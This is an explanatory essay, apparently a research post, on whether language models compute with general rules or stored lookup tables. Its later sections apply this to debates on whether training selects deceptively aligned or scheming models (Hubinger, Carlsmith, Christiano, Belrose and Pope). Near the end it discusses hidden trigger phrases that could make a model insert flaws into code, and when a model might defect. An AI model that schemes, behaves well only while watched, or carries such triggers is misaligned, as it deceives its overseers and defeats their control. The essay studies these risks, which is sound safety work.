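The model has no complete addition table, although it has room for one. There are 501,501 additions of two whole numbers with a result of at most 1,000, and their answers take about 5 million bits. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, the table would need about 1.4 million of the model's 8 billion parameters. The 3,200 neurons for addition have about 39 million weights, so the rules use more weights than the table would, although the same neurons may also do other work. The rules are probably easier to learn, because training can use a quarter of all additions to improve a rule about two even numbers, but only one addition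 to improve a table entry.

Nikankin and colleagues compared saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000, the earliest that did arithmetic well, to step 143,000. The rules accumulated gradually and explained most of the model's accuracy throughout, without the sudden switch between methods seen in the small networks that showed grokking. The comparison does not rule out a different method before step 23,000.

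### The last digit and the approximate size

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found more clearly separated paths for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One path looks up the last digit of the sum, while another estimates the sum's size. For 36 + 59, the first path gives a last digit of 5, which combines with the estimate to give 95.

The last-digit path uses only the 6 and the 9, and looks up the last digit of their sum, which is 5. The other path treats the problem as roughly 36 plus roughly 60 and places the answer between, say, 88 and 97. The only number in that range that ends in 5 is 95. Neither path has to carry a 1 from the units column, because the estimate already separates 95 from 85.

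The last-digit table has 100 entries, while a table of whole answers for numbers from 0 to 99 would have 10,000. The method is therefore a general rule for numbers of this size and can answer sums that never appeared in the training data. But the estimate has to be within about 5 of the true sum, however long the numbers are, which is 5 per cent of a sum near 100 but only five parts in a million of a sum near a million. Longer numbers would need further tables for the other digits and some way to handle carries, so this method resembles the shortcuts that small transformers learn for sequences up to a certain length.

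The two studies complement each other. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 estimates the size of the result, and a neuron for remainders on division by 10 handles its last digit.

### Symbols, words and code

If these small tables are reusable, they should work however a problem is worded. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. Many of the most important neurons were the same in all three formats. With attention and the earlier layers left intact, 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer preserved nearly all of the later feed-forward parts' performance on addition and subtraction.

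Accuracy still depended on the format. Llama-3-8B multiplied correctly 97 per cent of the time in code, 75 per cent in symbols and 65 per cent in word problems. Naganna and colleagues took calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication. Copying the activations of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

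The neurons' outputs therefore mean much the same thing in every format, which a table of complete questions would not explain. The experiment is weaker evidence about why the failed runs went wrong, because the copied activations may already have contained the answer.

### Comparing quantities

Similar rules appear when models compare measurements. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. If r₁ and r₂ are the numbers and s₁ and s₂ the sizes of the units, the first quantity is larger exactly when

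(log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂) > 0.

For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the first bracket is about 1.96 and the second is −2, in base-10 logarithms. They add up to about −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger.

The models were much less accurate when the total was close to zero than when it was far from it. For close comparisons of metric lengths, a formula that used only which number was larger and which unit was larger explained 76 per cent of the variation in Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences, while the exact total explained 2 per cent. These two cues are the same for 110 cm against 1.2 m as for 130 cm against 1.2 m, so a model that relied on them alone would get one of the comparisons wrong.

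Sasaki and colleagues also replaced parts of the model's internal vectors with parts from other comparisons. They could steer the answer most reliably through the parts representing the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units. But these two differences add up to the exact total, so the result would also fit a model that compares quantities exactly without first converting the units. Parts representing each quantity on a common scale also affected the answers more than chance would. Sasaki and colleagues conclude that heuristics explain the behaviour better than the alternatives they tested, but they do not rule out other methods.

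Heuristics and more exact methods may therefore coexist. Other researchers have found trigonometric representations of numbers in pretrained language models, similar to those that Nanda and colleagues found in a small transformer. Nikankin and colleagues regard these representations as one part of a larger mechanism. All these experiments require the model to answer immediately, whereas a model that writes out its working can add one column at a time.

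### Deleting memorized text

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues tried to remove memorized text from a model's weights while keeping its general abilities. Lucius Bushnaq, who argues that training approximates a search for short programs, was a coauthor. The method uses curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a particular direction.

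Small changes in certain directions can prevent a model from reproducing a memorized passage. Each passage depends on different directions, however, so the effect nearly disappears when averaged over many texts. For example, a direction with a curvature of 1,000 for one passage and 0 for 9,999 others has an average curvature of 0.1, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every passage has an average of 1. Directions with low average curvature should therefore hold more of the memorized text, and directions with high average curvature more of the shared skills.

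Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, from about 20 million tokens of text. For each weight matrix W they planned to edit, they recorded the vectors that entered it and the gradients at its output. From these they found typical input directions v_j and output directions u_i, and rewrote the matrix as

W = Σ C_ij u_i v_jᵀ.

The edit kept the terms with the highest estimated curvature until these made up 60 per cent of the total, and deleted the rest. It changed two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25.

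The main test used passages that, before the edit, the model could continue exactly for 48 tokens after seeing the preceding 64. After the edit, it could do this for 3.4 per cent of them. On a separate set of famous quotations, exact recitation fell from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8.

The effect on other abilities varied widely. The model kept 95 to 106 per cent of its original scores on logical reasoning and 93 to 99 per cent on questions that came with a source text. On factual questions without a source, it kept 74 to 86 per cent, and on mathematics with a lot of arithmetic, 66 to 74 per cent. Accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones. It fell by 78 per cent for naming companies' chief executives but hardly changed for naming countries' largest cities.

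In one word problem, the original model worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep and added them to get 260. The edited model wrote out the same steps but gave the total as 220.

This suggests that arithmetic depends on weights with narrow uses, as a bag of heuristics would. But Merullo and colleagues warn that such weights could also contain a precise and sophisticated mechanism that few inputs need. The damage to arithmetic therefore does not prove that the model memorized its sums.

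Their experiment on image classifiers gives clearer evidence that a general rule and stored exceptions can coexist. They trained a network with 86 million parameters on photographs and gave 10 per cent of the training images random labels, which the network could learn only by memorizing. Before the edit, it gave the memorized label for 82 per cent of these images and the true label for 11 per cent. After the edit, it gave the memorized label for 3.5 per cent and the true label for 67 per cent. Accuracy on new images also rose, from 67 to 72 per cent. The network had evidently learned a rule that could classify most of the randomly labelled images correctly, but the stored exceptions had overridden it.

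The evidence that curvature is the best guide is weaker. A simpler method that deletes the smallest components of a matrix, without using curvature, removed about as much memorized text from the language model but recovered fewer true labels in the image classifier.

The result is also relevant to the volumes of weights that Bushnaq uses to measure simplicity. A weight that matters only for one memorized passage looks almost free to vary when its effect is averaged over all the training data, but Bushnaq's bound still counts it toward the network's complexity.

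### A lookup table as a component

Engram, a design from Peking University and the company DeepSeek, gives a language model an explicit lookup table. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary transformers waste layers on reconstructing fixed phrases. They cite earlier work that traced how a model processes "Diana, Princess of Wales". The vector at "Wales" represents the country in the first two layers, a royal title by layer 4, and Diana only at layer 6. A table could provide that information in one step.

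At each position, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens. It first merges variants such as capitalized and uncapitalized forms, which reduces a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23 per cent. There are still far too many three-token sequences for each to have its own row, so a hash function converts each sequence into a row number by a fixed calculation. Unrelated sequences sometimes share a row. Engram therefore uses eight hash functions for each sequence length, each with its own table, so that two sequences are unlikely to share all eight rows.

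The rows contain vectors that the model learns during training. Engram joins the 16 retrieved vectors and computes from them a key k and a value v. It then compares the key with the current vector h at that position:

α = σ(h·k / √d).

Here d is the length of the vectors, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Engram rescales h and k before comparing them. After a small further adjustment, the model adds α·v to its own vector. α acts as a gate, so if the retrieved information does not fit the context, α is close to 0 and the information has little effect. In the trained model, the gate opened at the end of phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "Princess of Wales".

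### How large the table should be

Cheng and colleagues added Engram's lookup table to mixture-of-experts models. These models have many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token, so most of their parameters are inactive at any given token. Most rows of a lookup table are also inactive, so designers can replace some experts with table rows without changing the total number of parameters or the computation per token.

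They tried different splits in models with 5.7 billion and 9.9 billion parameters. Both models did best when the table got 20 to 25 per cent of the inactive parameters. In the larger model, this reduced the loss on new text from 1.7248 to 1.7109, which corresponds to raising the probability of the correct next token by about 1.4 per cent on average. With roughly 60 per cent of the inactive parameters in the table, the models did about as well as with no table. Larger shares made them worse, because too few experts remained for computations that depend on context.

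A large table does harm only if it displaces experts. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues kept the rest of the network fixed and added tables with up to 13 billion parameters. The loss kept falling as the tables grew.

They then trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters on the same 262 billion tokens. One had 72 specialized experts per layer. The other had 55, plus a table with 5.7 billion parameters that it consulted at layers 2 and 15 of 30. The model with the table scored higher on every benchmark they reported, including these:

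| Benchmark | Main content | Experts only | With table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| DROP | Reasoning about a given text | 55.7 | 59.0 |
| MMLU | Academic subjects | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 48.8 | 50.7 |
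| PopQA | Facts about people and things | 19.2 | 19.4 |

Individual differences can be noisy. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a gain of three points means solving about five more. The consistent direction of the differences is more convincing than any one score.

The largest gains in this list are in reasoning, although a lookup table might be expected to help most with recalling facts. The total number of parameters was the same, and experts can store facts too, so the table did not necessarily add much room for knowledge. Cheng and colleagues explain the gains in reasoning by the fact that the early layers no longer have to assemble familiar phrases, which leaves more layers for the rest of the computation. When they compared the two models' internal vectors, layer 5 of the model with the table most closely resembled layer 12 of the model without it.

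Stored tables take up parameters that a general computation could use, but they can also make that computation possible by leaving it more layers. This weakens any argument that assumes training must produce either a stored table or a general algorithm, but not both.

A test with long documents supports the same explanation. Cheng and colleagues stopped training the model with the table early, when its loss matched the other model's, then gave both the same extra training on long texts. When tested on finding several facts hidden in a long text, the model with the table found 97 per cent and the other found 84 per cent. On following chains of variable assignments, they scored 87 and 77 per cent. A general advantage in predicting text does not explain these differences, because the two models started with the same loss. The researchers suggest that the table handles relationships between neighbouring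 words, which leaves more of the model's attention for distant ones.

### Switching the table off

After training, Cheng and colleagues set the table's output to zero and left the rest of the model unchanged. The model retained only 29 to 44 per cent of its scores on factual questions, but 81 to 93 per cent on reading comprehension. It had apparently stored many facts in the table, but could still use facts from a text it was given. The test is limited because the remaining layers were trained with the table and had no chance to adapt to its removal. It also cannot measure the benefit of the layers that the table frees for other work, which requires a comparison with a model trained without a table.

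DeepSeek soon used the design at a much larger scale. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a September report, describes a model with 552 billion parameters in its main network and 196 billion, about a quarter of the total, in Engram tables. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also uses gated tables of this type but processes the retrieved vectors somewhat differently.

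Han, Jung and colleagues (*N-Gram Memories at Two Bits*, 2026) removed the lookup tables from both of these models and from a third, LongCat-Flash-Lite. The table below gives the scores before and after.

| Model | Table parameters | PopQA | Natural Questions | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 197 billion | 44.2 → 20.9 | 43.2 → 30.4 | 88.2 → 82.2 | 96.4 → 95.8 | 97.6 → 90.2 |
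| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 51 billion | 36.3 → 26.6 | 42.4 → 37.6 | 86.8 → 85.9 | 87.6 → 83.0 | 95.7 → 94.5 |
| LongCat-Flash-Lite | 31 billion | 11.8 after 26.6 | 10.4 after 26.2 | 28.5 after 80.8 | 13.0 after 90.8 | 9.1 after 68.9 |

The DeepSeek and Qwen models' scores fell most on PopQA and Natural Questions, which test factual recall. DeepSeek's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, barely changed. LongCat lost most of its abilities, and its score on MMLU fell close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. Its other layers evidently depended on the table for nearly everything, so its scores cannot be used to identify which knowledge the table contained.

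Han and colleagues also compressed the tables instead of removing them. At about two bits per parameter, DeepSeek's table shrank from 203 to 51 gigabytes, while the average score over 40 tasks barely changed (79.9 compared with 79.8). The useful information in this table therefore takes up at most about two bits per parameter, which is close to earlier estimates of how many facts ordinary weights can hold.

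### When training ignores the table

A model may not use a lookup table that is built into it. *Think Twice* (2026), a report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes two models with hashed tables for sequences of two and three tokens. During training on 805 billion tokens, the gates controlling the tables' output closed almost completely. After further training, the average gate value was at most 0.0141, and the table changed the model's internal vectors by less than 0.85 per cent of their length. Removing the table had almost no effect.

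The report suggests two reasons for the failure. The models' first two layers already combined up to four neighbouring tokens before the table was applied at layer 2, so the table added little. Each hash table also had only about 1.7 million rows, so common and rare phrases often shared a row. The developers plan a table with 50 billion parameters for the next version, to hold rare facts. The failure fits the explanation of Engram's success, since a table frees no layers if another component has already done the same work with little computation.

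Another weakness of fixed tables is that the same words always retrieve the same rows. The word "python" can mean a snake or a programming language, but it retrieves the same vector either way, and a gate can only scale that vector. In *MoME*, Li, Sigal and Liao (2026) gave each token several slots and let the model choose among them according to the context. They tested this on a model with 135 million parameters, adding 151 million table parameters. An ordinary table reduced the error on new text from 0.8785 to 0.8633 bits per byte, and context-dependent slots reduced it further, to 0.8610. Most of the gain thus came from adding a table, and a smaller part came from using context to choose the entry.

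## What the difference means for predicting which goals training selects

Some researchers predict the goals of future AI systems from the claim that training favours simple solutions. The prediction depends on what "simple" means, because a short program can need an enormous circuit, and a network can store separate answers in weights it already has. The main worry is deceptive alignment, also called scheming, in which a model behaves well during training only so that it can pursue another goal later.

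### A general planner with a short goal

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger argues that training produces deceptively aligned models by default. A deceptive model and an aligned one can behave identically throughout training, so performance alone cannot determine which one training finds. Part of his argument assumes that the outcome depends mostly on how simple each model is and little on the path training takes. He measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm the weights implement, regardless of how long that algorithm takes to run.

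Hubinger divides a model into a world model, a procedure that searches for ways to achieve a goal, and the goal itself. Any model that does well on hard and varied tasks needs a similar world model and search procedure, so the comparison depends only on the goal. An "internally aligned" model contains a full description of what its developers want. A "corrigibly aligned" model contains a pointer to it, such as "whatever this person wants", with enough detail to pick out the right thing in every situation. A deceptive model can have any long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins forever. It works out while running that it should please its developers for now, so its code need not describe what pleases them.

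If the full description takes 5,000 bits, the pointer 500 and the gold-coin goal 100, a program-length prior gives the deceptive model 2^400 times as much weight as the corrigible one. A more complicated objective would lengthen the description and probably the pointer, but not the gold-coin goal. Hubinger concludes that deception is the simplest option once the developers' objective is complicated enough.

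The deceptive model takes longer to run because it has to reason from its goal of gold coins to good behaviour. In a program, this extra reasoning adds almost no length, because the planning loop can run again, but in a single forward pass it needs more layers, each with its own weights. Code length is therefore a better measure for a model that reasons in writing, and so reuses its weights at each step, than for one that answers in a single forward pass.

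### Carlsmith's two measures

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith uses the term "re-writing simplicity" for Hubinger's measure, which is the length of the program you would get by rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. Parameter simplicity instead depends on how few weights the network uses to encode the algorithm. Carlsmith mostly prefers parameter simplicity because it does not depend on a choice of programming language and because there is a reason to expect training to favour it, since the weights an algorithm leaves free can be used to lower the loss in other ways.

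Carlsmith also warns against calling a model simple merely because it is probable. Under that definition, the claim that training favours simple models is true whatever training produces, so it cannot help predict the result.

Measuring simplicity in parameters weakens Hubinger's assumption that the models differ only in their goals. A schemer has to work out why good behaviour helps it and when to stop behaving well, and Carlsmith points out that this reasoning might need additional parameters. These could easily outnumber the parameters saved by a simpler goal.

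Carlsmith estimates how small that saving might be from the size of a concept. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters spends at most 1 per cent of them on 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters on average. But a schemer cannot save that million, because it needs to understand honesty to appear honest. By having a simpler goal, it can save only on the parameters that turn an existing concept into a goal.

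Carlsmith pictures the concepts as entries in a numbered database, and a goal as an instruction to "go for the thing stored at this location". If the developers' objective is at location 12,634 and a goal that motivates scheming is among the first 100, the two addresses take about 14 and 7 bits. For a more generous estimate, Carlsmith supposes that the model has 2^50 concepts. Each can have its own 50-bit address, so an efficient code needs at most 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, the aligned goal takes at most about 50 extra parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

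The estimate assumes that the aligned goal has an address of roughly average length. A code can give some concepts shorter addresses only by giving others longer ones. If training gives the shortest addresses to concepts it uses often, "follow the user's instructions" could have a shorter address than "collect gold coins for ever", which would reverse the advantage.

### What 50 bits could decide

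Under a program-length prior, the relative odds of two models depend only on the difference between their lengths. A difference of 50 bits changes the odds by a factor of 2^50, or about 10^15, even though 50 bits are a negligible share of a trillion-parameter model. If training sampled from such a prior and the two models were equal in every other way, it would almost always select the model with the shorter goal.

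The condition that the models predict equally well is very strict. Fifty bits spread over 20 trillion training tokens is 2.5 × 10^(−12) bits per token. If the aligned model predicted the data better by more than that on average, a Bayesian learner would prefer it. Hubinger assumes that all the models perform perfectly in training, which rules out such differences. Real models make mistakes, and a schemer that occasionally misjudged what its developers wanted would lose far more than 50 bits.

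A small difference elsewhere in the code, such as a slightly longer routine for deciding when to deceive, could offset a gap of 50 bits, which is about six characters of ordinary program text. Carlsmith also finds it unclear when the constant that depends on the choice of universal machine matters to the argument. It could easily matter for a 50-bit gap, because changing the programming language can shorten one program by more than 50 bits while lengthening another.

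Parameter simplicity puts very little pressure on training. A single feed-forward neuron in Llama3-8B has about 12,000 weights, so 50 weights are less than 0.5% of one neuron. At 3.6 bits per weight, they could store 180 bits of training data, an improvement of about 10^(−11) bits per token over the whole run. An improvement that small would be undetectable in a gradient step computed from a few million tokens, because the random differences between batches are much larger.

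Experiments on modular addition give another reason to doubt predictions from small differences in program length. Networks that had already learned the rule went back to stored answers when trained on small subsets, even where a program for the rule would have been thousands of bits shorter than the answers. If training can favour a solution that much longer on such a simple task, a 50-bit difference is weak evidence of which of two goals it would favour.

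Hubinger measures how hard it is to avoid deception in bits "underwater". At 10 bits, developers might avoid it with a modest change, such as combining several models, while 10,000 bits might require an entirely different way of training. Carlsmith's 50 bits are much closer to the 10-bit case, if the goal really is the only difference.

Carlsmith also points out that if training strongly favored short goals, and "maximize hydrogen" were the shortest long-term goal, training should produce models that pursue hydrogen even if their training was all about gold coins. Carlsmith doubts this, partly because the path training takes probably matters. But if concepts prominent in training are easier to turn into goals, training is also more likely to select the developers' own objective.

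Counting possible goals gives a similar number. If all 2^50 concepts could motivate scheming and only one made the model aligned, there would be 2^50 scheming goals for every aligned one. Belrose and Pope object that counting every possibility equally gives wrong predictions about ordinary learning. There are 100 million pairs of four-digit numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and almost every function that fits 992 training examples gives wrong answers elsewhere, yet a network trained on 992 examples did generalize. This count treats every possible lookup table as equally likely. Hubinger replied that counting programs, including their unused bits, does not predict memorization. Even so, counting goals still requires evidence about how much of weight space each goal occupies.

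### Whether a minimal circuit can be deceptive

If a preference for short programs leads to deception because short programs can run for a long time, a preference for small circuits might prevent it. In *Open question* (2018), Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", an optimizer that solves the problem only because doing so serves some other goal.

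Christiano expected the answer to be no. Suppose a circuit that predicts someone's behaviour first computes whether predicting well serves its own goal, and always concludes during training that it does. Replacing all the gates for that reasoning with the constant answer "yes" would give a smaller circuit that makes the same predictions and could never decide to stop predicting well.

This intuition is hard to prove because the reasoning may not sit in a separate block of gates. Someone could scramble the circuit cryptographically so that no efficient procedure could extract the useful part. A smaller circuit might still exist, just as a short program that prints a hash collision exists even if nobody knows how to write it. A proof would therefore have to show that the smaller circuit exists without giving an efficient way to build it.

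Hubinger answered in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that some tasks probably do have a deceptive minimal circuit. The argument treats a task as a set of situations, with actions, rules for what happens next and rewards. A policy π chooses an action in each situation, and V_T(π) is its expected total reward on task T. The reduction goes as follows:

1. Assume a set S of tasks for which the smallest circuit with an average reward of at least B works by searching for a good policy and then running it. The tasks might all have the form "classify this image, given these training examples".
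2. Assume that on at least one task in S, the policy that this circuit finds and runs is deceptive.
3. Combine the tasks into one large task. At the start, chance selects one of the original tasks with equal probability. The situations, actions and rewards are then those of the selected task, and there is no way to move from one task to another.
4. The expected reward on the combined task is the average over the original ones:

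V*(π) = (1/|S|) Σ V_T(π).

5. A circuit therefore scores at least B on the combined task exactly when it averages at least B over S. The smallest circuit is the same in both cases, so the single combined task has a minimal circuit that is deceptive in some situations.

If several circuits tie for the smallest, the conclusion applies to at least one of them. The proof is short, and a commenter noticed that it uses no properties of deception or search, so one could replace "deceptive" with any other property that a circuit shows in some situation. The argument therefore depends on whether the two assumptions are true.

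Hubinger finds the assumptions plausible because a quick search can find a slow policy. The outer circuit has to be small, but it may contain a learning procedure that picks policies for another property, such as a short description. Christiano's trick of cutting out unnecessary reasoning applies to the wiring of the outer circuit, but not automatically to a policy that the circuit constructs while running. Christiano later called the argument reasonably convincing, but hoped that a safe method of search could also reward models for using the same method in their own internal searches.

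### The giant lookup table

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubted that the smallest circuit would search at all. People train image classifiers because they don't know how to write them directly, but a directly written program would be faster if they could find it. The argument that rules out unnecessary deception in the smallest circuit should also rule out unnecessary search, leaving only the search's result. Without a preference for short programs, Shah argued, any search has to compete with a giant lookup table.

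In a predictable environment, the table needs only the actions along one good path. Suppose a task takes 1,000 moves, with 16 options at each, and the circuit receives the current move number as input. About 3,100 gates can store the whole path, with roughly 1,100 to recognize the move number and 2,000 to produce the four bits of each answer. A search of 10^9 steps would take about 3 × 10^10 gates, ten million times as many. But if each move has two possible random outcomes, there are 2^60, or about 10^18, possible histories after 60 moves. A table that needs a different answer for each history is infeasible, as Shah acknowledged. Shah's alternative was a set of nested conditions that identify the task and apply hard-coded heuristics to it.

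Hubinger replied that a minimal circuit differs from a fast program and that a giant lookup table would "definitely lose out". The difference is real, and Shah came to accept it. A program can store a table with 2^40 rows and look up one row directly, while a circuit needs gates for the whole table, about 3 × 10^10 of them if the answers have no pattern. But the table still beats a 10^9-step search on inputs of up to about 40 bits, and it can win on longer inputs if only a few of them matter.

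Hubinger also replied that some sets of problems are too large for any table, giving the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function. A quadratic function of ten variables, for instance, has 65 coefficients that affect where its lowest point lies, so at 16 bits each the input has 1,040 bits. Even if only a tiny fraction of the 2^1,040 possible inputs describe a bowl, no table could cover them.

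The same example also supports Shah's preference for direct methods over search. Solving the ten linear equations that locate the lowest point takes roughly 430 multiplications, or about 1.3 million gates at 16-bit precision. Gradient descent needs about 110 multiplications per step, or 330,000 gates, so it would have to finish in about four steps to match the direct solution. Showing that a lookup table needs more gates than search therefore doesn't show that search is the smallest circuit. Some other convex functions have no such formula, and for those an iterative search may well be the smallest circuit.

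Hubinger expects a lookup table to be the smallest circuit when there are few problems, and a learning algorithm to be smaller when there are many. If a learning algorithm takes 10^15 gates and each hard-coded solution takes a billion, the learning algorithm is smaller beyond a million problems. If the solutions can share 99 per cent of their gates, it is smaller only beyond about 100 million problems. Nobody has shown where natural tasks fall on this scale, so the assumption that their smallest circuits perform search is unproven.

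Even a settled answer would not apply directly to training, because training does not minimize the number of gates. Developers fix the network's size in advance, and Hubinger describes running time in such a network as more a hard limit than a gradual penalty. Christiano thought his question mattered little in itself, because almost all realistic learning methods strongly favour simplicity, for instance by reusing weights.

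### Many responses instead of one goal

Networks may also use the hard-coded heuristics that Shah proposed for circuits. If a network can store context-specific responses in few weights, training could select a collection of them rather than a general planner with one compact goal or a full description of the developers' wishes. Suppose that a planner takes 10 million weights, while a response to one kind of situation takes a single neuron with 12,000. The planner would then take fewer weights only if it replaced more than about 800 such responses, and the network would need enough layers to run it.

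Belrose and Pope argue that networks learn many heuristics that different contexts activate, and that people describe the resulting behaviour as a goal. They call a separate "goal slot" inefficient, quoting the researcher Beren Millidge's point that a planner able to pursue any goal must keep information that is useless for its current one. Nikankin and colleagues found bags of heuristics in networks doing arithmetic, which is consistent with this argument, although subtracting two numbers requires much less planning than running a company.

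A model with an explicit objective need not pursue it in every possible way. In an example from Belrose and Pope, a hospital's planning system samples N plans from a language model, scores each for the risk of a malpractice suit, and picks the one with the lowest risk score. With a very large N, they expect it to choose plans that exploit errors in the scoring, such as endlessly cleaning an operating room without ever operating, but they do not expect it to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery. The system's behaviour depends on both the objective and the plans the language model tends to generate, so the length of the objective alone does not predict it.

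If a network has no separate goal, "the simplest goal" has no fixed meaning. An observer can look for the shortest description of its behaviour, but several descriptions may fit the training data equally well. If the network does have a goal, how simple that goal is compared with others depends on whether we measure code length or the number of gates. "Collect coins for ever" and "collect coins in this session" have almost the same code length, but a circuit that looked 1,000 times further ahead by simulating every step would need about 1,000 times as many gates for the simulation. A network could avoid needing those extra gates by learning a quick estimate of long-term value, but training would have to provide evidence for that estimate.

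*LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* (2026) extends the idea by describing a language model as an enormous collection of shallow mechanisms that overlap in the same weights and pass results to one another. Since each mechanism is too shallow to scheme, safety training could strengthen the good ones and remove the bad ones. The post's guess is that a trillion-parameter model contains fewer than a quadrillion of them, few enough for thorough training to check nearly all.

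Storage limits count against that hope if the number is near a quadrillion. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a trillion parameters store 3.6 × 10^12 bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit for each of 10^15 mechanisms. The mechanisms would have to share most of their weights, so training could not adjust each one separately. Checking them one by one would also leave their combinations untested, including about 5 × 10^29 pairs. A commenter similarly objected that logic gates are as shallow as a mechanism can be, yet enough of them together can carry out almost any program. The post treats written reasoning as the main complication, because it lets a model chain many shallow steps into a long computation.

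### Long inputs, copied plans and rare triggers

Stored responses can replace planning only where situations recur. No network can store responses to more than a tiny fraction of the possible long inputs, so most of what a model does with unfamiliar text must come from rules of some kind. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* makes the same point about programs, where a program that stores a large enough table is longer than one that computes the function, even with the most efficient encoding of the table's entries. But a rule can be as simple as addition, so these rules need not amount to a planner with a goal.

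This limit matters most for the behaviour that worries Hubinger. A scheme that lasts 30 exchanges, with ten possible replies at each, could unfold in 10^30 ways. Stored responses could cover the first few exchanges or some familiar patterns, but adapting to every reply requires computation. Developers who give models long and varied tasks therefore have less reason to assume that the models' behaviour comes from tables rather than goals.

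A model can be unsafe even if it does no search. For short inputs, a table can store every output of a long search. If the search produces harmful actions, the table will too, and someone inspecting the table for signs of planning would find none. A model trained to imitate another model's decisions could likewise reproduce the results of planning without doing any planning. The copy would be less able to adapt to new situations, but it would be just as dangerous in the situations it covered.

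Storing a conclusion also weakens the hope that deception takes too much time. A deceptive model need not work out on every input that good behaviour serves its goal. Hubinger has pointed out that it could store its understanding of the developers' objective and look it up, which would remove most of the extra computation. It would still have to detect when circumstances had changed enough for it to defect.

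A stored trigger could do that with few gates and weights. A specific twenty-token phrase takes about 340 bits to specify, and a circuit can recognize it with fewer than 700 gates. Storing those bits at 3.6 bits per weight takes about 95 weights, plus whatever the network needs to change its behaviour. The trigger could make a model insert a flaw into computer code, refuse a dangerous request or hand control to a person. A preference for small circuits or few weights does not favour any of these behaviours over the others.

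Being easy to store does not by itself make such a trigger likely. If a phrase never appears in the training data, the loss does not reward a special response to it, and weight decay slightly penalizes one. Someone who adds examples containing the phrase can make the loss reward that response. Belrose and Pope expect scheming to be unlikely partly because networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly. That tendency is no guarantee, since the image classifier that Merullo and colleagues trained learned arbitrary labels for thousands of individual photographs.

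### Hubinger's later views on priors

Hubinger considered whether a preference for speed could counteract the advantage of short goals, but doubted that developers could use one and still get models that generalize. Hubinger's evidence in the 2022 talk came from translation networks of different sizes. The smallest networks that could fit the training data almost perfectly made the worst predictions on new data, while larger ones did better. Hubinger inferred that short programs describe the real world better than fast ones, and that developers will move further towards simplicity as they look for models that generalize.

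The experiment is weak evidence about small circuits. The smallest network that gradient descent can fit to the data may have to use nearly all its weights to store individual examples, even if a much smaller circuit computes the rule. For addition modulo 113, a search for the smallest circuit would find the rule, while a network with barely enough weights to memorize the answers might not find it. Hubinger's broader concern, that almost every alternative prior chooses "something like lookup tables", applies better to tasks with little data or short inputs.

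Hubinger has since written that essentially all his hope for the preferences of neural networks comes from their being unlike a pure simplicity prior. For him, a departure from program length is good, whereas Belrose, who has a different kind of simplicity in mind, thinks that simplicity itself favours alignment. Hubinger once thought that a circuit-size prior might rule out deception, but no longer does. He thinks a prior that reasonably excludes deception is out of reach for now, and expects to learn more from experiments, including ones on models that researchers have deliberately trained to behave deceptively.

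*Returning to ARC* (2026) says it is still quite possible that training will produce models that scheme or that seek reward for its own sake. According to the post, developers can only crudely control how a model generalizes, and they cannot penalize these outcomes by training on behaviour alone.
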